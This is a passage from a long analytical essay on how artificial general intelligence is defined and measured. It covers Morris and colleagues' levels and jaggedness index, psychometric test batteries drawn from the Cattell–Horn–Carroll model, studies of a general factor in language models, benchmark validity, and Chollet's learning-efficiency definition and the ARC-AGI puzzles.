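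These are good reasons to leave a system's inner workings out of a test, but they do not show that inner workings have no part in what general intelligence is. Morris and colleagues seem unsure about this themselves. They write in a footnote that progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI. If general intelligence consisted only in capabilities, better ways of looking inside a machine would give no reason to redefine it. The footnote makes more sense if capabilities are the best evidence of general intelligence we have at present.

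The bottom row of the grid depends on something besides capability. Calculator software beats everyone at long division, so by performance alone it belongs at level 5 with Stockfish, but it is at level 0 as "non-AI". Amazon Mechanical Turk is also at level 0, although it can handle a wide range of tasks at a human standard because humans do them. The word "artificial" is enough to exclude Mechanical Turk, but a calculator is just as artificial as a chess program. The grid must therefore separate those two by how they work, or merely by which programs people are used to calling AI.

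The first principle does not exclude Block's lookup-table machine. If someone could build one that did most cognitive tasks as well as a skilled adult, including tasks that involve learning, it would count as a Competent AGI unless the tester classed it as non-AI, like the calculator.

### Does metacognition bring processes back in?

Metacognition sounds like a process, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) defines it as monitoring one's own performance and correcting course when necessary, as when a procrastinating student gets a D and starts to study harder. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include three kinds of metacognitive task: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and social abilities such as working out what other people think.

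A tester can check all three by observing the system's behaviour. To test learning, the tester lets the system practise an unfamiliar task and compares its results before and after. To test whether it knows its limits, the tester asks it to estimate its chances of success on each of many tasks. If it succeeds on about 80 of every 100 tasks it gave an 80 per cent chance, its estimates are good, however it arrived at them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* also relies on behaviour. It gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which repeatedly failed a chess endgame task. The agent kept using a bad strategy, although it could have checked its positions with chess software it had already loaded.

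Learning is the hardest of the three to treat this way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts continuous learning among the problems researchers still have to solve. AI models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). But a model can keep notes and consult them next time. If its results then improve as much as a person's would, it has learned by any behavioural standard, even though nothing in the model has changed. Someone who denies that this is learning is applying a mechanistic criterion, which the first principle rules out.

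The metacognitive requirement can therefore stay behavioural. Morris and colleagues also explain why it is needed, which they mostly don't do for the rest of their scheme. They point out that nobody can optimise a system for every possible use in advance, so a general system has to be able to learn. This suggests a different definition, in which general intelligence is the ability to learn and a long list of mastered tasks is only evidence of it. Murray Shanahan, whose definition is among the nine they reviewed, had similarly described AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

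### Which tasks, and how many?

The grid cannot classify a system precisely because it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. They propose no benchmark because they think developing one is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. Burnell and colleagues have since drawn up a list of faculties from human cognitive psychology.

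The answers that the 2023 proposal does hint at do not fit together well. The third principle treats metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality, but the section on testing leaves open whether metacognitive tasks should be compulsory. If they are not, a system that cannot learn could fail all five learning tasks on a list of 100 and still pass the other 95.

Morris and colleagues are also unclear about what share of the benchmark a system must pass. They write that a system has the generality required for a given level if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark at that level. A few lines later, they expect the figure to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not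 an AGI at a given level. Taken strictly, this would require an AGI to do every task that people typically can.

Suppose a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and performs like an unskilled person on the other 30. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, and an Emerging AGI if it means at least 90 per cent.

The size of the tasks matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose one of the 30 failed tasks is "reading maps", and a new committee replaces it with 50 tasks, one for each kind of map. If the system fails them all, it has passed 70 tasks out of 149, which is less than half. If the committee instead splits one of the passed tasks into 201 smaller ones, and the system passes them all, it has passed 270 out of 300.

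| List of tasks | Share passed | "Most" means over half | "Most" means at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 70% | Competent | Emerging |
| One failed task split into 50 | 47% | Emerging | Emerging |
| One passed task split into 201 | 90% | Competent | Competent |

Splitting tasks can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a second system passes only 60 of the original tasks, including map reading. After the committee splits map reading into 50 tasks, the second system passes 109 out of 149, or 73 per cent, and is well ahead of the first.

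Real lists differ by at least this much without being unreasonable. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, mention a US government database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills, while leading psychological theories of cognition have about ten to twenty broad categories.

Whoever draws up the list decides how much each ability counts. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, since the choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts. A tester could weight tasks by how much people value them, in keeping with the fifth principle, but that principle covers social and artistic value as well as economic value, and the three have no common unit.

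Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do, so part of Morris and colleagues' proposal is a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They accept that a system might pass and still fail a task nobody has tried, but argue that the remaining failures will eventually be so specialised or unusual that people can treat the system as general "for practical purposes".

That is a sensible rule for a regulator or a customer. It also shows that they do not equate generality with passing the benchmark. If they did, a system that passed could not turn out to be less general than it seemed. The benchmark provides evidence about a wider range of abilities, and the choice of tasks determines how good that evidence is.

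### Five grades of generality

The grid has six rows but only two columns, so a system can only be rated narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for a system that can do nothing, and apply them to four systems.

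| Grade | What the system can do | Systems, as rated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
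| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None of the four |
| G.5: Fully general | All human cognitive tasks | None of the four |

The objection applies more to the table's columns than to the definition behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but their table has only two columns for it, narrow and general. They would put a fully self-driving car in the narrow column with AlphaGo, although driving takes a much greater variety of skills than Go. The five performance grades do distinguish the two systems.

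The grades measure performance less precisely because they have no percentiles. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider Claude better at complex goals and record this on a separate scale. The grades also depend on how domains are counted. G.4 requires a system to cover most domains, so someone has to decide whether driving is one domain or several, just as someone has to decide whether map reading is one task or 50.

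### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg later described a shorter scale of his own, from minimal AGI to full AGI, in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises his definitions. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence comes after full AGI.

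Legg also proposed a test in two stages. The system must first pass a suite of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a task of this kind that it fails. If they find none, it counts as a minimal AGI.

This criterion resolves much of what the 2023 proposal left open. The relevant tasks are those that ordinary people can do, so nobody has to be a polymath to set the standard. The system has to pass all of them, so nobody needs to calculate the share it passes or list compulsory tasks separately, and splitting one task into 50 gives no advantage. The search for failures also makes it harder to pass by preparing for a known exam. The criterion remains behavioural even though the searchers may look inside the system, because what they learn there only helps them find failures.

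Someone still has to decide what counts as typical and what share of people counts as "most". The verdict also depends on how skilled and patient the searchers are, much as the result of the imitation game depends on the judge. But a weak team can err only by overlooking failures, and a stronger team can correct its verdict later. Such a correction makes sense if being a minimal AGI is a fact about the system that the searchers are trying to discover.

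In the interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and put full AGI three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure and said it was premature to claim AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

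These forecasts are easy to confuse with forecasts of something more demanding. CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to Legg's full AGI. So when Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, he may not have been predicting the same event as Legg.

### Uneven ability

AI systems can be brilliant at some hard tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this "jaggedness". The grid mentions this problem but does not measure it. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure it.

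They first express a model's result on each task as a distance from the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A *z* of 0 means average human performance, and a *z* of 1 is better than about 84 per cent of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. The method limits *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result does not dominate the others. The list of capped scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of those scores is its jaggedness index. An index of 0 means that the model has the same capped score on every task.

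Their example uses only AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. They don't endorse either test as a good measure.

| | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual reasoning (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3 per cent at mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent at visual reasoning. Its successor improved at both, but more at visual reasoning, so its abilities were more even.

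The index, like the levels, depends on the reference population. The mathematics baseline comes from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Adults in general would do far worse. If they did so badly that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cap of 3, its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0 with no change in the model. Jaggedness is also defined relative to humans, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the average person counts as smooth, even though people are better at some things than others. The measure is meant to show where a model differs from people, and Morris and colleagues stress that a "human-level" system need not be "human-like".

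The 2026 paper also describes the levels differently. In 2023 a system's level was the minimum it reached on most tasks. Now it is the "floor" of the system's general capability, and its special strengths are spikes above that floor. If the floor is a system's weakest ability, this is a much stricter standard. The system that passed 70 tasks out of 100 would have a floor at Emerging, however "most" is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores combined are above the human average, but its floor would be well below that average.

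Under a strict floor, failing 50 copies of a task is no worse than failing one, so duplicate tasks don't distort the result. But adding one obscure puzzle that a brilliant system cannot do would sharply lower its level, and leaving out enough of its weak points would make its level too high. On a benchmark of only the two tests above, Gemini 3 Pro would be a Competent AGI, because it beat the human average on both. Morris and colleagues do not say how many tasks the floor must cover or whether it allows exceptions, so it is still unclear which tasks count.

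They also concede that the floor may be a poor guide to a system's effects. A very uneven system could transform parts of society long before its weakest abilities reached the level of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an internal model that addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AGI Society reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The proof would matter just as much even if the model that found it could not read a map. This weakens one of the original reasons for the first principle, that a system's effects depend on its capabilities, because the capabilities with the largest effects may be the spikes, which a system's level does not record. Morris and colleagues reply that a system probably needs some minimum level of memory or planning ability before its strengths have much effect, and they recommend tracking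 both the floor and the spikes.

Neither the floor nor the index explains why abilities are uneven, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* offers a partial explanation. Competent adults have weak points too, but they notice when something is going wrong and use their strengths to compensate. An AI system that does not do this will fail at a task even when it has other skills that could solve it, as Claude Code did with its chess positions. If that is right, this ability, metacognition, is one of the causes of breadth, and a benchmark that counts it as five tasks out of 100 gives it far too little weight.

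## Batteries built from human cognitive psychology

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to others. Psychologists have worked on such a list for people for more than a century, and two groups of AI researchers have adapted their work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned a leading model of human abilities into a score from 0 to 100 per cent. At Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues chose ten faculties and decided not to combine the results into a single score. Both groups assume that tests designed for people can reveal the same abilities in machines.

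### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

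The simplest model of this pattern treats each test score as a mixture of *g* and something specific to the test:

score = λ*g* + specific part

If the scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, two tests with the same λ correlate at λ². With λ = 0.7, the correlation is 0.49, and *g* accounts for 49 per cent of the differences between people on each test. In real data the share is usually 40 to 50 per cent.

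Factor analysis is the statistical method used to look for such hidden quantities in a table of correlations. It also finds clusters of related tests. For example, two vocabulary tests correlate more with each other than with a test of mental rotation (imagining how a shape looks when it turns). The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model arranges the results in three layers, with the general factor at the top. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the model, at least implicitly.

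These correlations let a psychologist give someone a dozen short tests and draw conclusions about abilities the tests didn't cover. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one typically score about one above average on the other.

Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the well-established statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Spearman attributed *g* to a kind of mental energy. On rival accounts, *g* is only a summary of test results, which are related because different tests draw on overlapping processes or because developing one ability helps develop others. If either account is right, *g* reflects how human minds develop, and we have less reason to expect it in a machine.

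### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as good as a well-educated adult's. They took ten domains from the broad abilities in the CHC model, which one of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, helped to create, and gave each domain a weight of 10 per cent. They left out touch, smell and bodily movement, combined several kinds of speed into one domain, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each domain is divided into parts worth a set number of points. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each.

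| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
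| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

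GPT-5's total was 58 per cent at first, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) still quotes that figure. Neither of the two OpenAI models earned any points for storing new memories or any of the four points for avoiding false recollections. One question on false recollections asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign.

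No 2026 model seems to have a total score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) uses the same old figures, which are certainly out of date. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra was tested on learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments and scored 99.9 per cent using OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7 per cent using the standard software.

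In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the 2025 scores to suggest that we are "already halfway to AGI". Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had strengthened this confidence. A score of 57 is more than half of the 100 points, but nobody has shown that a point in one domain takes as much progress as a point in another. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while memory storage stayed at zero, and gaining the ten points available there might take one good idea or many years of work.

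### What the average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90 per cent, despite having a form of "amnesia". It would rank above a system that scored 85 per cent in every domain, even though the second system could remember what it had been told the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, the domain scores shouldn't be averaged. Taking the lowest score would fit the comparison better, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, hiding the large improvement between them. They would also both score zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The group therefore recommends publishing the full profile along with the total.

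The averaging doesn't weaken the definition, because an AGI needs 100 per cent, and a system can get that only with full marks in everything, whatever the weights. Splitting map reading into 50 tasks could turn Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI into an Emerging one, but here it wouldn't change which systems get full marks. The weights matter only for scores below 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would also be reasonable. They affect Khoja's forecast, for example. A system could score 96 without being able to plan, work out what other people believe, or infer a hidden rule from feedback, because those three abilities are worth only four points together.

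Most well-educated adults would not get full marks, however, because the questions range from calculus and Iran's Guardian Council to musical judgment and mental rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, which is a higher standard than a college degree. The score therefore doesn't match the definition of AGI it is supposed to make precise, which refers to a well-educated adult.

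*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten domains come from psychological theory and were fixed in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favoured system fails. This is a real advantage, but it does not show that these are the right ten domains.

### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues drew on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as test scores, and arrived at a different list of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

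Mathematics makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score but is not one of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Attention and metacognition are faculties, but neither has its own domain in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Memory is one faculty but three domains. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as a domain, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Evidently, anyone drawing up such a list from human psychology has a good deal of choice. Burnell and colleagues accept this and say they wanted a practical framework, not the definitive account of cognition.

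Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** It attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in difficulty and format.
2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms and how uncertain that figure is.

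A failure of memory therefore remains visible however well the system does elsewhere.

The people in the second stage should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The 2023 levels instead compared a system on each task only with adults who had the relevant skill. The new standard is easier to meet on specialised tasks. In most countries, for example, the median adult knows no Finnish, so even a very poor translator from Finnish would score above the median. An advantage of the new standard is that the same people take every test, so researchers can find out how many real people would meet it.

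A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties may outperform surprisingly few people on every one of them. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system has shown that it can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. It beats half the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If human scores on *n* faculties follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5 with one another, roughly as ability tests do, the chance that a person falls below the median on all of them is 1/(*n* + 1). A system exactly at the median on all ten would therefore outperform only about one person in eleven on every faculty. Likewise, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, so a definition of AGI that required this would exclude most people.

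Burnell and colleagues do not propose such a definition. They say that a system with this profile would probably do well in many real situations, but that even one at the 99th percentile in every ability would need further scrutiny. The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems, because good tests did not exist for many of the abilities. In March 2026 they announced a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

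### The same test can measure something else

Decades of research help to explain why a person fails a psychological test, but the same explanation may be wrong for a machine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports an example from a test of spatial working memory. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player keeps track of which boxes could still hold the token.

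Eleven people took the test. With pictures and no record of their moves, they scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. With a record, they scored about 0.98, so the test was difficult for them because they had to remember. The language models always had the full record and did not need to remember anything, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. While a low score from a person suggests poor working memory, GPT-5's low score mostly shows that it had trouble using what was in the picture.

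Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns, are a standard measure of fluid reasoning. On a version with letters and symbols, Grok 4 Fast led GPT-5 by 15 percentage points when both chose from eight answers, but trailed it by 5 points when both had to write their own. The items were the same, so which model seemed to reason better depended on the answer format. People did much better with pictures than with symbols, while models generally did better with symbols. The human samples were small, with only nine people taking the symbol version, but the differences between formats are large enough to justify Burnell and colleagues' demand for variety.

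Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot store memories may keep an entire conversation in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. Part of their objection concerns behaviour, since keeping everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last for weeks. A longer test would reveal these problems. But they also say that looking things up in an external store cannot replace "holistic, integrated memory".

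That remark relies on a mechanistic criterion, and so does the claim that a model cannot learn by keeping notes. The tests are behavioural, so a system that passed them all with the help of notes would earn the full ten points. Burnell and colleagues avoid the conflict by asking how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. But they still have to decide for each test whether a system may use its surrounding software.

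### The search for a general factor in language models

There would be more reason to give language models human tests if their scores on different tests correlated as people's do. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores.

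Most other studies also find a strong common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found one when they analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that one factor fitted the data, with some extra links between tests of similar content. However, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) better explained the results of 29 models on 27 tasks.

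A strong common factor can arise without general intelligence. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 together, scores in spelling, arithmetic and sprinting would all correlate, because older children are better at all three. Size may have a similar effect among language models. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for size. When Kearns used a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

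Release date has a similar effect. Krakauer examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation. It still explained 77 per cent after he removed the general improvement over time, so the trend was only part of the reason. Krakauer lists other reasons, which don't apply to a random sample of people: developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train many models on overlapping text, and aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks.

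The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released since September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. A real decline would mean that models are becoming more specialised as they improve, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

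The middle layer of the CHC model matters more for these batteries than the general factor does. Hendrycks and colleagues test every domain separately, so they do not need to infer memory from mathematics scores. But within a domain, they use a few tasks to measure a broad ability, and the evidence that such tasks measure the same ability comes from people. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four CHC groups, but the data did not fit. They had classified a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two other tests in its own group. They may have misclassified the test, since its designers did not have CHC in mind, but the grouping that works for people still did not hold for the AI systems they tested.

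The batteries in these studies also did not include anything like long-term memory storage. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storage. In people, that combination suggests a brain injury, and a psychologist who inferred GPT-5's memory from its mathematics score would have been badly wrong.

Gignac and Eva Szodorai have suggested using the term AGI for the correlations, because general intelligence in humans appears at every level of ability. This would change the subject of the debate, because correlations belong to a population and not to a single system. A population of weak systems could show them as easily as a population of highly capable ones. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "artificial general ability", partly because none of their tests was spatial and partly because the models might be showing learned achievement rather than intelligence.

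### What a benchmark score supports

Weak links between tests and the abilities they are meant to measure are common in AI. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. Reynolds explains why more questions of the same kind may not help. Suppose a model does well on questions about legal texts that the examiner supplies. Its success could reflect general legal reasoning or only an ability to answer questions about supplied legal texts. Only a test that required the model to find the current law itself would distinguish between the two. Some vendors claimed that the way they had built their legal research tools prevented invented answers, but a later study found such answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

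Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by defining AGI by tasks rather than datasets. Doing well on a particular dataset is usually necessary for solving a task but not sufficient. Examiners can use the best tests available at the time, and should rephrase questions to catch systems that have memorised the answers. Under this definition a test can give the wrong result, which is impossible under a strict operational definition. But someone has to judge when a system has really solved a task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

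Burnell and colleagues go further and treat their list as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to test this. They call the list a starting point, and think that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines will have others that people lack. If a system with nothing like human attention did everything people do, attention would have to come off the list. A definition of "general intelligence" could not be wrong in this way, so the list is a theory of what a system needs to be generally intelligent. The theory presupposes some other idea of what general intelligence is.

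General intelligence seems to mean the ability to cope with whatever comes up. Neither battery tests this directly, although both include some learning of new things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that breadth in the CHC approach means covering many domains, and does not require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions. A system could therefore earn full marks on every task psychologists have devised and still be slow to learn a new one.

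## Chollet's learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by what it can already do. He argued that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill for that task. The paper introduced a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test this efficiency. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third version of the test in September 2026, but the foundation that runs the test still does not call Astra an AGI.

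### How developers buy skill

Developers can build knowledge of a task into a system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give it a huge amount of practice. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action, and looks up the most similar one for each new situation. With unlimited practice data it could master almost any video game, but nothing it learned would help with a different one.

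Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers, just as the puns of Block's lookup-table machine came from the people who wrote its list. Chollet extends the point to machines that learn, since a large enough body of training data can supply skill that programmers would otherwise have to build in.

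### The definition in parts

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. To make this exact, he uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did. He expresses three of the four parts of his definition as fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough.

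- **Scope** is the range of tasks that count, each with a value chosen by whoever is doing the measuring.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of the program is still missing if you have the system as it started and the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in practice. It is zero if that behaviour also works in the test.
- **Priors** are the part of the program that the system contained before it began to practise.
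- **Experience** is the new and relevant information that the system receives while practising. Repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing.

The contribution of each task is then roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope, weighted by the value of each task. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.6. Leaving skill and value aside, the quick learner gets 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 and the slow one gets 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

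This definition is theoretical and nobody can compute it, but it applies to untested systems and explains why chess misled people. It also depends less on the reference machine than Legg and Hutter's measure does. A difference of 1,000 bits could overturn their weights, but it changes a fraction of a million-bit program's length by only a tenth of a percentage point. Such differences can still add up, because experience is a sum over every step of practice.

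A program that starts with a finished solution to every task in the scope scores zero, because it has nothing left to generalise. This rules out a program that has simply memorised the solutions, but not Block's machine. The machine's list includes conversations in which someone teaches it a new game, and it plays the game as well as Aunt Bertha would. A program that simulated Bertha in every possible conversation could print the whole list, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long that would take. By this measure, the list contains hardly more information than Bertha does, so under Chollet's definition the machine is about as intelligent as she is. Chollet mentions that computing time could be added to the definition, but he leaves it out.

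The scope is the most arbitrary part. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and recommends the range of tasks that people can learn. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb.

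Chollet says his definition is meant to be useful to researchers and is not the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence can be wholly reduced to it. Someone who learned quickly and then forgot everything would be a hard case for Chollet's definition, as would a wise old judge who no longer learns much.

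### From coloured grids to games without rules

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers innate in humans, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. Giving only a few examples limits the test-taker's experience of each rule, and keeping one set of puzzles private stops developers from preparing answers.

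Chollet listed the test's weaknesses. He had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required, nor shown that people who do well on them do well at anything else. He warned that his hopes for the test might turn out as wrong as Allen Newell's hopes for chess.

People found the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 per cent. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By November 2026 the best scores were 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

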